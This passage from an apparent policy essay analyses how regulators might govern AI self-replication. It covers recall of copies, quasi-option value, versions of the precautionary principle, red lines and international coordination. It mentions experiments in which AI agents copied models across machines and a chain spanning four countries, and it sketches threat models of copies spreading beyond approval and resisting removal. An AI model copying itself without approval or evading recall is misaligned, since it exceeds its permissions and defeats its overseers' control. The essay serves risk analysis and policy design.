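A success rate per copy is therefore a poor guide to r. A method that almost always deletes every copy in the second week will almost never do so in the fifth. Cutting the failure rate per copy to a tenth helps about as much as finding the copies ten days earlier, because the population grows roughly tenfold in that time. A typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. By then there would be about ten copies and a 90% chance of deleting them all, which is good enough in the worked example if L is 500 but not if it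 is 5,000. Even that 90% may be optimistic, since a company that finds a copy on its own network hasn't found the copies on other networks.

The calculation counts the recall as a failure if even one copy survives. This is a little too strict, because a survivor's line may die out by chance. If each survivor's line had a 20% chance of dying out, as at R = 2 in the earlier table, the chance of eventually clearing 1,024 copies would still be less than 1 in 3,500.

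A more important assumption is independence, meaning that the outcome for one copy doesn't affect the chances for any other. Copies on the same network or type of device would tend to survive or disappear together. Suppose the 1,024 copies sit in 32 groups of 32, and each group has a 99% chance of being cleared completely and otherwise survives whole. The chance of clearing everything is then 0.99³², or 72%, instead of 1 in 29,000. At the extreme, if a recall reaches either every copy or none, the chance is 99%. The average number of survivors is about ten in all these cases, but linking the copies' fates shifts the risk from usually leaving a few copies to occasionally leaving hundreds.

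The outcome therefore depends on the number of copies if the failures are independent, and on the number of separate hiding places if they are strongly dependent. This assumption matters much less if defenders act early. With eight copies and a 1% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one can't exceed 8%, however the failures are related, so early discovery gives at least a 92% chance of finding every copy. After 30 days, that chance could be almost anything, depending on how the failures are related.

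Independence matters again if defenders search twice, because a second search helps a lot only if it looks in places that the first one missed. Two immediate searches, each with an independent 99% chance of finding each copy, would have a 90% chance of clearing all 1,024. But the copies that survive the first search are probably the hardest to find, perhaps because they are on machines that were switched off or unmonitored. If the second search found each survivor with only a 50% chance, the chance of clearing everything would be 0.6%.

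The cost of recall also grows with the population. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) models equipment whose resale price falls over time or as a firm installs more of it. The price can become negative, for example if the firm has to restore the land it has used. In the worked example, if each deletion cost 0.2 units, deleting 1,024 copies would cost about 205, which is above the limit of 200. Permission would then be wrong even if the recall were certain to succeed.

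Dixit and Pindyck find that a firm should exit sooner when exit is getting harder. In one of their cases, a firm buys equipment for 3 and can resell it for 1. If those prices stay fixed, it should keep the equipment until an index of demand falls to 0.098. If the resale price instead falls by 20% per period, it should sell earlier, when the index reaches 0.246. The firm's decision to invest hardly changes, because it expects any exit to be a long way off. This last finding doesn't carry over to releasing copies that double every few days, because the chance to recall them may be gone within a month.

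A regulator who has already permitted replication might be tempted instead to wait too long before recalling the copies. In the worked example, if recall is certain to work and costs 50, this regulator should leave the copies alone until the chance of harm passes one in four, while a regulator who had not yet permitted replication would refuse above one in six. The gap is rational if recall will be just as easy next week. But if the copies double in three days, the chance to recall them may be gone before firmer evidence arrives, so the regulator should start the recall on weaker evidence than it would need if the cost of recall were fixed.

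### What a regulator should ask for

These results suggest requirements that become stricter as recall gets less reliable or the possible loss gets larger. The table gives them for three sizes of loss, using the other numbers from the worked example. It assumes that the number of copies doubles every three days and that each deletion independently has a 99% chance of success.

| Possible loss, L | Chance of recall needed | Most copies at discovery | Latest discovery | Successful recall drills in a row |
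|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 67% | 40 | 16 days | 8 |
| 5,000 | 97% | 3 | Just under 5 days | 98 |
| 50,000 | 99.7% | None | Never soon enough | 997 |

In the last row, even one copy is too many, because a 99% chance of deleting it is below the 99.7% required. Discovering the copies earlier wouldn't be enough. Unless defenders find a better way of deleting copies, the regulator has to wait, just as if no recall were possible.

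The limits on numbers and time favour small trials. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments with AI while people can still limit the damage, along with reforms that make adoption easier to reverse. An isolated network keeps a small trial small, and if the isolation fails, recall is a second defence that works better when there are fewer copies. The trial should therefore be small enough that defenders could clear every copy if it got out. With these numbers, that means at most 40 copies if L is 500 and 3 if L is 5,000.

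The regulator can then use Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit to decide when to enlarge the trial. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cases where time also lets people develop remedies, which become harder to apply at larger scale. The speed limit is still the best policy they find. For replication, the remedy is recall, and the regulator would raise the cap as recall drills succeeded at each size. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with the same guarantees, only this one gives the regulator no reason to abandon it halfway, which is useful when a developer expects the regulator to give in.

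Early discovery requires monitoring to be in place before anything goes wrong. A regulator who permits replication and only then starts building a system to find copies will use up part of the 16 days, or all of the five days, building it. Deciding who may order a recall and what evidence they need will also use up that time if it is left until then.

The regulator should also see proof that recall works before giving permission. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that recall always works and a one-third chance that it never does. If the regulator doesn't know which is true, permission and waiting are both worth 90. If a quick drill could settle the question first, the regulator would permit replication when recall works, which is worth 105, and wait when it doesn't, which is worth 90. The weighted average is 100, so the drill is worth 10 units, half the immediate benefit of permission.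 This is quasi-option value applied to knowledge about recall instead of knowledge about harm. The drill loses this value if it comes after permission, because the regulator can no longer act on a bad result.

The last column of the table shows how many successful recalls in a row it would take to be 95% confident that recall works as often as required. If it worked less often, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. A risk-neutral regulator needs fewer successes, because only the average value of r matters in the formula. For a loss of 5,000, a risk-neutral regulator who initially considered every value of r equally likely would need only about 31 in a row, instead of 98. The larger number suits a regulator who puts extra weight on not granting permission by mistake.

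Either number assumes that the drills resemble a real recall. A drill would prove little if the searchers had placed the copies themselves, if the copies made no attempt to hide, or if defenders had rehearsed on the same machines. Palisade's team ended its four-country chain easily for the first of these reasons. As with the steel plant, a recall may fail in the conditions in which people need it. A regulator could allow for this by having one team hide the copies and another find them, and by setting r below the rate the drills produce.

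### Does better recall invite more risk?

If recall makes permission easier to justify, better recall could lead to more releases and perhaps to more lasting harm. Abel and colleagues' theory gives this objection some support, because a put option makes a firm in their model more willing to invest. Their result assumes that the firm weighs its own gains and losses correctly, so it isn't evidence of how developers or regulators would behave. But the worked example shows that the effect can arise even when no one makes a mistake.

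With L = 500 and r = 0.6, the regulator waits, learns whether replication is harmful, and never suffers the loss. If r rises to 0.7, the regulator permits replication. Replication has a 10% chance of proving harmful, and if it does, recall has a 30% chance of failing, so better recall has raised the chance of losing 500 from zero to 3%. It has also raised the expected value from 90 to 91.5, so a risk-neutral regulator should accept the added risk. Someone who thinks lasting harm deserves extra weight could reasonably refuse, and would require a recall rate well above two-thirds.

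The effect is worse when the decision-maker doesn't bear the whole loss. If a developer in the worked example collected the full benefit of 20 and paid for any recall but bore only half of L, releasing the copies would look worthwhile once r reached 0.25, instead of 0.67. For values of r between those two, the developer would release the copies even though the public would be better off waiting.

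Overconfidence has a similar effect, and it does the most harm when the possible loss, L, is large. Suppose a regulator believes that recall works 98% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. If L is 500, permitting replication is the right choice at either figure, so the mistake does no harm. If L is 5,000, the regulator permits replication, believing it is worth about 95. It is really worth 55.5, and waiting would have been worth 90.

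Recall is still worth developing, because copies may spread without permission, either by accident or because a criminal releases them. Suppose the regulator refuses permission but there is a 10% chance that someone releases the copies anyway. With no recall, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 500 = 5. If recall works two-thirds of the time, the expected loss falls to 2 without the regulator taking any extra risk. The danger comes from using recall to justify a release, particularly when the developer that stands to gain from the release also reports how well recall works.

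## What does the precautionary principle add?

The calculations so far depend on p, the chance that replication proves harmful. The regulator in the worked example put p at 10%, but nobody has a reliable figure. If it were below 4%, the right decision would have been to permit replication at once. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against serious harm before the evidence for it is conclusive. Some of these rules are attractive here because they need no probabilities, but the rules differ greatly in what they require.

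### From a forbidden excuse to a forbidden activity

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. They agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't require any particular measure, and the word "cost-effective" leaves room to weigh costs and benefits. Under this principle, a developer couldn't claim permission merely because nobody had yet proved that replication was harmful, but a regulator could still decide by comparing b with pL.

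The Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, is stricter. It calls for precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) similarly distinguishes weak and strong versions of the principle. In the weak version, uncertainty is not a reason against taking precautions, whereas in the strong version it is a reason for taking them.

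In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a burden of proof changes the regulator's decision. A clean result from a test that detects 60% of harms leaves a 4.3% chance that replication is harmful. Permission in the second period then has an expected value of about 74, so a regulator who weighs gains against losses will grant it. If the developer instead has to show with 99% confidence that replication is harmless, the regulator will refuse until someone builds a test that detects at least 91% of harms.

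When no useful test is coming, the regulator in the example gains nothing by waiting, so quasi-option value (QOV) implies permitting replication now. A burden of proof on the developer has the opposite result, because the absence of a test counts against the developer and the refusal may last indefinitely. Unlike Gollier and colleagues' economic account of precaution, Principle 15 and the Wingspread statement do not depend on expected scientific progress.

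An outright ban is stricter still, because no evidence can lift it. Under the Beijing wording, a developer could meet the burden of proof by showing that a system can't copy itself, but not by showing that its copies would be harmless.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that strong precaution gives no guidance, because every course of action carries some risk of serious harm. A ban on genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage but leave some people malnourished. A regulator who must avoid both dangers can neither permit the crops nor forbid them, and doing nothing has the same effect as one of those choices. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, partly from a mistaken belief that nature is benign.

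The objection works against a rule that applies to any serious harm. Permitting uncontrolled replication might release copies that nobody can remove. Refusing it might cause a hospital to lose its records during a network failure because no engineer was there to approve a copy. Both harms are serious, so the rule would forbid both permitting uncontrolled replication and refusing it.

A rule that applies only to catastrophes avoids the objection if only one of the options could cause a catastrophe. This is roughly true of unapproved copying, because a local breakdown caused by refusing to copy is not a catastrophe. The objection applies again if refusing could also be catastrophic. For example, a hostile population of AI copies might spread faster than people can approve copies of a program designed to remove it. Nobody has shown that this is likely, but the same is true of many disasters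 cited in favour of the ban.

Sunstein proposed two narrower principles in place of the general one. Under his principle for irreversible harm, governments should give up something extra to keep their options open while they learn, which is the reasoning behind QOV. In the worked example, the regulator gives up 20 in benefits to avoid an expected loss of 50.

His principle for catastrophic harm goes further, though neither principle automatically requires a ban. Under it, governments should take very large losses seriously even when they are unlikely, count the social disruption that follows a disaster, and be willing to pay for a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. He allowed that when nobody can assign probabilities, governments might reasonably act to eliminate the worst case, provided they consider what they would lose by doing so.

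### Choosing by the worst case

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save a stronger rule by limiting when it applies. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a thought experiment where people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) points out that Rawls knew maximin is often a poor rule and argued only that his imaginary situation made it rational.

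Gardiner turned the special features of that situation into conditions for precaution. People should choose by the worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, little to gain above the minimum that the cautious option secures, and other options that could have intolerable outcomes. He also limited the rule to realistic outcomes. Without this limit, any imaginable disaster would call for precautions. Hopster calls the limit a plausibility requirement and notes that the philosopher Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" serves the same purpose.

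Unlike the calculations in earlier sections, maximin compares only the worst outcomes in the worked example. Permitting replication now has a worst outcome of −480, while never permitting it and waiting for a perfect test both have a worst outcome of 0. Waiting may also bring a gain of 100, which a permanent ban can't, so even someone who chooses by the worst case has no reason to prefer a permanent ban if a perfect test is coming.

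If the test can miss some harms, permission after a clean result could still end in a loss of 500. Maximin therefore favours refusing for good, whether the test detects 10% of harms or 99%, and only a perfect test could change that. Better recall makes no difference with these numbers. When recall works 90% of the time, permission has a higher expected value than waiting, but its worst outcome is still −480. Even with certain recall, the worst outcome is 20 − 50 = −30, so a regulator following maximin would refuse.

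### Does uncontrolled replication meet Gardiner's conditions?

The absence of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition to establish. The laboratory experiments measured how well AI agents can copy a model, not how likely a population of copies is to do serious damage. That likelihood depends on who starts the replication, what the copies try to do and how defenders respond. But a regulator who doesn't know the exact figure might still be confident that p lies between 1% and 30%, say, and maximin would make no use of this knowledge.

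Whether people have little to gain depends on how much the rule covers. If it covers only unapproved copying, they give up little, especially if operators can approve backup machines in advance. In the worked example, narrowing the rule this way would shrink b and presumably the later gain, G. A rule against the ability to replicate would be more likely to fail this condition, because the skills that let an agent copy itself, such as installing software and managing servers, also make it useful to an engineer.

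Refusing permission secures a minimum only if nobody else releases copies. Suppose a criminal might do so anyway. The worst outcome of refusal is then a loss of 500, while the worst outcome of permission is a loss of 480, because the public has already collected the 20. Maximin now favours permission, which is absurd if the criminal is unlikely to succeed. The rule is a sensible guide only when the cautious option rules out the disaster.

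The hardest condition to meet is that the outcomes be intolerable and realistic. For uncontrolled replication to cause a catastrophe, the copies would have to spread faster than defenders remove them, reach important systems, and do damage on a very large scale. Anthropic's and Palisade's experiments make the spreading more plausible, though the machines had weak defences. The experiments provide no evidence about damage on that scale, and copies that run on television boxes and write a page an hour seem unlikely to cause it. Copies of a far more capable model might, so a regulator could reasonably find that the condition holds for some models and not others.

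Critics also doubt whether Gardiner found the right conditions. *There is no core to precaution (2009)* disputes that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and holds that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation matches them better. These practices can't be ranked from weak to strong. On this view, regulators would do better to ask which practices help with AI copies, such as isolating tests or rehearsing recalls, than to ask whether a single principle applies.

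Steigleder and colleagues make a more damaging criticism. Rawls could stipulate a single decision maker and two well-defined options, but governments facing climate change have neither. A country that cuts its emissions may drive its polluting industries abroad, and nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like. Measures against a catastrophe may also carry catastrophic risks. Steigleder and colleagues argue that people can't avoid weighing such risks, though a precautionary principle appeals to them partly because it seems to spare them that work.

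Replication is a simpler problem than climate change in one respect, because people know what refraining from unapproved copying involves and it doesn't require rebuilding the world's energy supply. But as with climate change, there is no single decision maker. Several companies, many governments and an unknown number of criminals can each decide whether to release copies, and no single regulator has authority over most of them.

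### The argument from ruin

The statistician and essayist Nassim Taleb defends a strong precautionary principle on different grounds. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) confines it to actions that could cause ruin, a loss from which a whole system can't recover. A gambler who loses everything can't take the next bet, however good it is. For actions that could cause ruin, the paper requires near-certainty that the action is safe and places the burden of proof on those who want to act. It accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else.

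They give several reasons for treating ruin separately. One is that small risks accumulate. If each exposure carries a chance ε of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of surviving n exposures is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Someone who faces a 1% chance of ruin each time has a 37% chance of surviving 100 exposures, and someone who faces a 0.01% chance has the same odds of surviving 10,000. Each risk may look reasonable by itself, but anyone who keeps accepting it will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

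They also argue that ruin is an infinite harm, since it lasts for all future time. Any chance of it, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit. In the worked example, if L is infinite, b can exceed pL only if p is exactly zero. That would require a test that catches every harm and a recall that is certain to work.

Their remaining argument is that people usually learn from accidents, but evidence of ruin comes too late to use. Taleb and colleagues doubt that controlled experiments can fill the gap, because no experiment can reproduce every condition that a new technology will meet in a complex world. They think scientists can more reliably find out whether harm would spread, by studying how the parts of a system are connected. They therefore apply the principle to genetically modified crops, because the crops can spread and interbreed with wild plants, but not to small-scale nuclear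 power, because the damage from an accident would stay local.

This also lets them answer Sunstein's charge of paralysis. A person who crosses a street carelessly may die, but the mistake doesn't kill everyone else, and others can learn from it. They want people to keep experimenting wherever "local failure serves as information for improvement", and they recommend barriers that stop harm from spreading. For AI, that would leave room for replication tests on isolated networks. Uncontrolled copying across the internet looks much more like the modified crops they describe, since it spreads by itself through a highly connected system.

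### Has anyone shown a risk of ruin?

Many readers of the paper replied that its conclusion about crops depends on an assumption. *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (2016), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that defends agricultural biotechnology, objects that Taleb and colleagues simply assume the crops can cause ruin and then deduce that they eventually will. It adds that a ban would deny people benefits already known to be significant. In another article on the site, *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*, the risk writer David Ropeik accepts the logic but finds that none of the studies the paper cites points to ruin.

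The same gap exists for AI copies, because harm that can spread isn't necessarily ruinous. Ordinary computer worms have spread around the world without bringing civilisation down. Taleb and colleagues would call this argument the Russian roulette fallacy, because surviving a few dangerous actions doesn't show that the next one is safe. They are right that past worms are weak evidence about an AI system that can plan and adapt. But this reply shows only that critics can't rule out ruin. It gives no reason to think ruin is possible, and Taleb and colleagues themselves apply the principle only where there is a genuine risk of ruin.

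Another weakness of the accumulation argument is that the 37% figure assumes each exposure carries a separate risk. But in the worked example, the regulator doesn't know whether replication is harmful, and the answer is the same for every exposure. The next table shows three situations in which the first release has a 1% chance of causing ruin.

| Where the 1% comes from | Chance of surviving 100 releases |
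|---|---|
| Every release carries a separate 1% risk | 37% |
| A 10% chance that each release carries a 10% risk, and otherwise no risk | 90% |
| A 1% chance that replication always causes ruin, and otherwise no risk | 99% |

In the middle row, people also learn from surviving. After 20 releases without disaster, the chance that replication is the dangerous kind has fallen from 10% to about 1.3%. In the top row, they learn nothing from it, because they already know the risk and it never changes.

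Separate risks are more realistic if each release involves a different model. A clean record with this year's models is weak evidence about next year's, which may have new capabilities. The argument from ruin is therefore stronger against a standing policy of letting every new model replicate than against a single release. But ruin is certain in the long run only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. If the risk started at 1% and developers halved it with each release, the chance of surviving an endless series of releases would be 98%.

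Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Taken literally, this means that a population of AI copies that sent spam forever would do infinite harm, although nobody would call that ruin. They avoid this result by limiting their argument to the complete destruction of a system or of some irreplaceable part of it, so it doesn't cover AI copies that are merely hard to remove.

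If abstaining also carries some chance of ruin, both options have infinite expected harm, so comparing expected harm can't decide between them. The regulator would have to ask which option makes ruin less likely, which requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities. Taleb and colleagues dismiss this kind of objection, calling warnings of famine without genetically modified crops "a deceitful strategy" because there are other ways to feed people. That reply works when safer alternatives exist, as they mostly do for unapproved copying.

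They also warn that active attempts to prevent a disaster may add new systemic risks, and prefer stopping the activity that creates the danger. A ban on uncontrolled replication fits that advice, but releasing a self-spreading program to hunt down hostile copies would not.

A regulator can keep most of what is persuasive in the argument without treating the loss as infinite. If L were one million units in the worked example, granting permission in the second period would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about one in ten thousand. In practice this would rule out release for a long time, but very strong evidence could still change the decision.

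### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Buchak's position falls between judging options by their average outcome and judging them by their worst. She argues that people who agree on every probability and every value may still reasonably differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes. A cautious person might, for example, square the probability of the better outcome, so that a 90% chance gets a weight of 81% and the worse outcome gets the remaining 19%.

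With this weighting, the value of permission in the worked example falls from 60 to 6, while the value of waiting for the truth falls only from 90 to 81. The immediate benefit needed to justify permission rises from 50 to 95, whereas maximin would require more than 500. Buchak's rule is therefore much more cautious than the conventional one, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh the danger, and a regulator who follows the rule has to count the losses that precautions cause.

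She also gives a reason for governments to be cautious on behalf of others. If we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume they give worse outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. Future people can't tell us their attitudes, so climate policy should lean heavily towards avoiding the worst outcomes. The same reasoning applies to owners of machines around the world who would have to live with AI copies that somebody else released. She adds that attitudes to risk matter most when a choice can't be repeated, because good and bad luck have no chance to even out.

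This approach still needs probabilities, which Buchak doesn't see as a defect. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that giving worse outcomes more weight is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

### When values are uncertain as well

People may be unsure about values as well as probabilities. For example, they may have no settled view of how to compare a loss of human control over part of the internet with a delay in useful technology. Martin Peterson showed in 2006 that several precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable rules of choice. In response, some philosophers have argued that precaution is most useful when people are unsure how to compare outcomes. Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson had assumed people can compare all outcomes, so his proof left out the cases that matter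 most.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the contradictions remain without that assumption. His first theorem concerns a rule based only on the total chance of catastrophe. Two policies might each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would probably cripple one country's networks under the first policy and every country's under the second. The rule treats both policies as acceptable because the total chance is the same. But if everything else is equal, we should choose the policy that makes the worse catastrophe less likely.

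A defender of precaution can avoid this by dropping the claim that equal chances of catastrophe make two policies equally acceptable. Stewart's second theorem is harder to avoid because it uses a weaker rule, under which people must reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe and the chances are not negligible. This rule is incompatible with ever accepting the more dangerous of two options that have the same possible outcomes. Anyone who keeps the rule must reject the more dangerous option in every such pair, even if it is also more likely to bring a benefit, however large.

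People sometimes defend absolute rules, such as red lines, by saying that no amount of convenience can be compared with a catastrophe. Stewart shows that an appeal to incomparable values doesn't by itself make a strict rule compatible with trade-offs. Anyone defending a red line this way has to say openly that no trade-offs of this kind are acceptable.

He then looks at a rule that uses trade-offs first and precaution second. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the idea in work on imprecise probabilities, where a decision maker considers a range of probabilities instead of just one. The decision maker first keeps only the options that are best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities and values, then chooses the one whose lowest expected value across the reasonable probabilities is highest.

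The table applies this to the worked example. The regulator no longer assumes that p is 10%, so the columns give the expected value of each choice for different chances of harm.

| Choice | 1% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 114 | −60 | −180 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 99 | 70 | 50 |
| Wait for a test that detects 60% of harms | 97 | 10 | −50 |
| Never permit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the regulator thinks any figure from 1% to 30% is reasonable and expects a perfect test. Permitting now is best if the true figure is low, and waiting is best if it is high, so the regulator keeps both options in the first step. It discards never permitting, which is not best anywhere in the range. In the second step, it chooses waiting, because the lowest expected value of waiting is 70, compared with −60 for permitting now. Uncertainty about L doesn't justify a permanent ban either, since waiting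 for a perfect test is better than never permitting whatever the size of the loss.

With the weaker test, waiting still comes out ahead over the same range, by 10 to −60. But if the regulator can't exclude a 50% chance of harm, never permitting passes the first step and comes out ahead in the second. If the chance of harm is above one in three, even a clean result from this test would leave too much danger to justify permission. Under this rule, the case for a lasting refusal therefore depends on the quality of the test and the range of reasonable estimates, both of which researchers can improve.

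Stewart contrasts this with a proposal by Paul Bartha and colleagues that reverses the order, so that the decision maker first makes catastrophe as unlikely as possible and only then considers expected value. If a loss of 500 counts as a catastrophe, this rule favours waiting when the test is perfect, because waiting is as safe as never permitting and brings a larger gain. With any imperfect test, the rule favours never permitting, even if the test would miss only one harm in a million. Stewart notes that some people will dislike both orders, because they would accept a little less safety to gain a vast benefit and would also give up a modest benefit to gain a vast improvement in safety. He doesn't know of a precise and coherent rule that allows both trades.

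## Can irreversibility justify an absolute ban?

Quasi-option value can't justify an absolute ban by itself. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, a regulator who expects to learn the truth should refuse permission today unless the immediate benefit, b, exceeds pL, which is 50. If the possible loss, L, were 5,000, b would have to exceed 500. The threshold rises in proportion to the loss, but a large enough benefit would always exceed it. Quasi-option value also can't support a permanent ban, because a regulator who has decided never to permit replication gets none.

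In practice, the threshold for permission may still be too strict for anyone to meet. If operators can approve backup machines in advance, b might be only 5. Permission today would then be right only if the chance of harm were below 1% with L at 500, or below 0.01% with L at 50,000. On most plausible estimates, a flat refusal would be right today, but it could become wrong once a good test had found no problem.

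People who want an absolute ban therefore need a further premise. They might hold that the loss is unlimited, that officials can't be trusted to grant exceptions, that countries can agree only on a simple rule, or that one reckless actor could take away everyone's option to wait.

### Losses without limit

Taleb and colleagues made the bar infinite by treating ruin as an infinite loss. Ranking harms instead of adding them up can also make it infinite. A lexical ranking works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. A regulator who gives catastrophe lexical priority picks whichever option makes it least likely and considers other benefits only when two options are equally safe, so no value of b can justify a more dangerous option.

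This avoids a difficulty with infinite losses, because the regulator can still compare two options that both carry some risk of catastrophe. But two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so even a tiny difference decides the choice. If letting an AI system copy itself during a flood would save a thousand lives but raise the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, the regulator would have to refuse. If somebody showed that self-copying defensive software lowered that chance by the same amount, the regulator would have to allow it, whatever other damage it did.

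Lexical priority would also forbid much more than unapproved copying. Every server a company adds gives thieves another place to steal the weights, so approved copying would have to stop too. It could also rule out some research. If a contained test has a 2% chance of letting a model out, and replication has a 10% chance of being disastrous, the test carries a 0.2% chance of disaster. The regulator could run it only if the results were likely to prevent a bigger risk elsewhere.

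Ignoring any chance of catastrophe below some cut-off, such as one in a million, makes the rule usable but no longer absolute, because a developer can get permission by reducing the risk below that level. In the worked example, that would take a test that misses fewer than about nine harms in a million. The cut-off also has to apply to a whole policy rather than to each release, because small independent risks add up.

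Some absolute bans don't depend on the size of the loss. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces AI red lines to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. It cites the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit certain risks as intolerable instead of managing them. In ethics, an absolute constraint usually forbids an act that wrongs somebody, such as torture, even when the act would do more good than harm. Copying a program doesn't in itself wrong anybody. An AI system that installs itself on a stranger's computer does wrong the owner, but this is a form of trespass, and few people think trespass is always wrong, whatever is at stake.

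A loss can justify very strict rules without being infinite. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that accepting even a 10% chance of human extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how people manage other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They concede that bans are not usually the best response to dangerous technology. Because their argument depends on the size and probability of the loss, evidence that lowered the probability would weaken it.

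### Should officials be able to make exceptions?

Even if making trade-offs is right in principle, the people who have to make them might do it badly. Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, and standards, whose content a judge or official settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) argues that a rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand, while a standard takes more work to follow and enforce, because every driver and judge has to work it out again. People can also find out more easily what a rule requires, which makes them more likely to comply.

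A fixed rule suits unapproved copying fairly well. If nobody can recall the copies, a judgement after the event comes too late. In Palisade's experiment, a model spread through four countries in under three hours, which would leave officials little time to consider the merits of the copying. Developers can also build a simple instruction into an AI system more easily than a duty to be reasonable, and an inspector can check compliance by comparing the system's logs with the list of approvals.

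But a regulator could also apply a standard in advance, by reviewing each request before any copying. Whether this is better than a flat ban depends on how often the reviewers are wrong. Suppose developers make 100 requests. In 95 of them b is 20, so permission is 30 worse than waiting. In the other five b is 100, so permission is 50 better than waiting. A flat ban loses the 250 (5 × 50) that those five would have gained. If reviewers get a share e of each kind wrong, they gain 250(1 − e) from the five and lose 95 × 30 × e on the 95. They do better than the ban only if e is below about 8%.

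Larger losses make the test harder to pass. If L is 5,000, permission in the 95 bad cases is worse than waiting by 480. Even if permission in the five good cases is still better by 50, the reviewers have to be wrong less than about 0.5% of the time. Pressure from developers could easily push their error rate above that. A developer knows more than the reviewers about what it would gain, has a strong incentive to exaggerate, and can apply again after a refusal.

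AI researchers disagree about how much this matters. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them, mainly about AI systems that do AI research. One, who used to work at a leading AI company, described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Others thought fixed lines too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Transparency works well for a danger that builds up gradually, since governments can respond to what they see, but it helps less with an irreversible act unless the reports arrive beforehand.

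Kaplow's analysis supports a rule, but not necessarily one without exceptions. He treats how detailed a law should be as separate from whether lawmakers fix its content in advance. A law that forbade unapproved copying except to machines the operator had registered would still be a rule. The government could also rewrite it every two years. If hurried officials make mistakes, that is a reason to take the decision away from them, but not from lawmakers who have had time to study the evidence.

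### Does a clear line help countries cooperate?

The best evidence on this comes from laboratory games about climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put players into groups of ten. Each player could give up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe followed and every player lost €15.

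When players know the threshold, reaching it together is in their own interest. If everyone gives 15 chips, each spends €6 and avoids a loss of €15. A player who then holds back a single chip saves €1 but causes the catastrophe for the whole group, so nobody has a reason to cheat. A group can still fail, because a player who expects the others to give too little has no reason to give. The players need to coordinate, and talking to each other helps.

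In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. With the €0.05 from the pool, that player gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, while the group as a whole gets back €2. Each player therefore does better by leaving the giving to others, even though everyone would be better off if they all gave more.

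The players behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Groups that knew the threshold cooperated to avoid it, but cooperation collapsed in groups that did not know it. Players with an uncertain threshold pledged less than they had proposed, then gave less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference.

Cooperation drops sharply once uncertainty about the threshold passes a certain level. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would succeed below this level and fail above it, and their experiments strongly supported this. With the payoffs above, a €1 chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips. Better science can therefore make little difference for years and then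 suddenly make an agreement possible.

These results partly support the campaign for red lines. Nobody knows how capable or how numerous AI copies would have to be to do lasting damage. A vague duty to stay clear of that point lets each country go slightly further than the last, whereas everyone can understand a rule against unapproved copies. But the players respected the threshold because crossing it cost them €15. Crossing an agreed line carries no automatic penalty, and the line may not be where the danger begins. If a country crosses it and nothing happens, the others will conclude that the real danger is further off. The agreement changes what countries do only if they can detect a breach and penalize it.

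Contributions in the game also add up, so generous players can make up for a stingy one. But if nobody can recall AI copies, nine careful countries can't make up for a tenth that releases them.

### One actor can use up everyone's option

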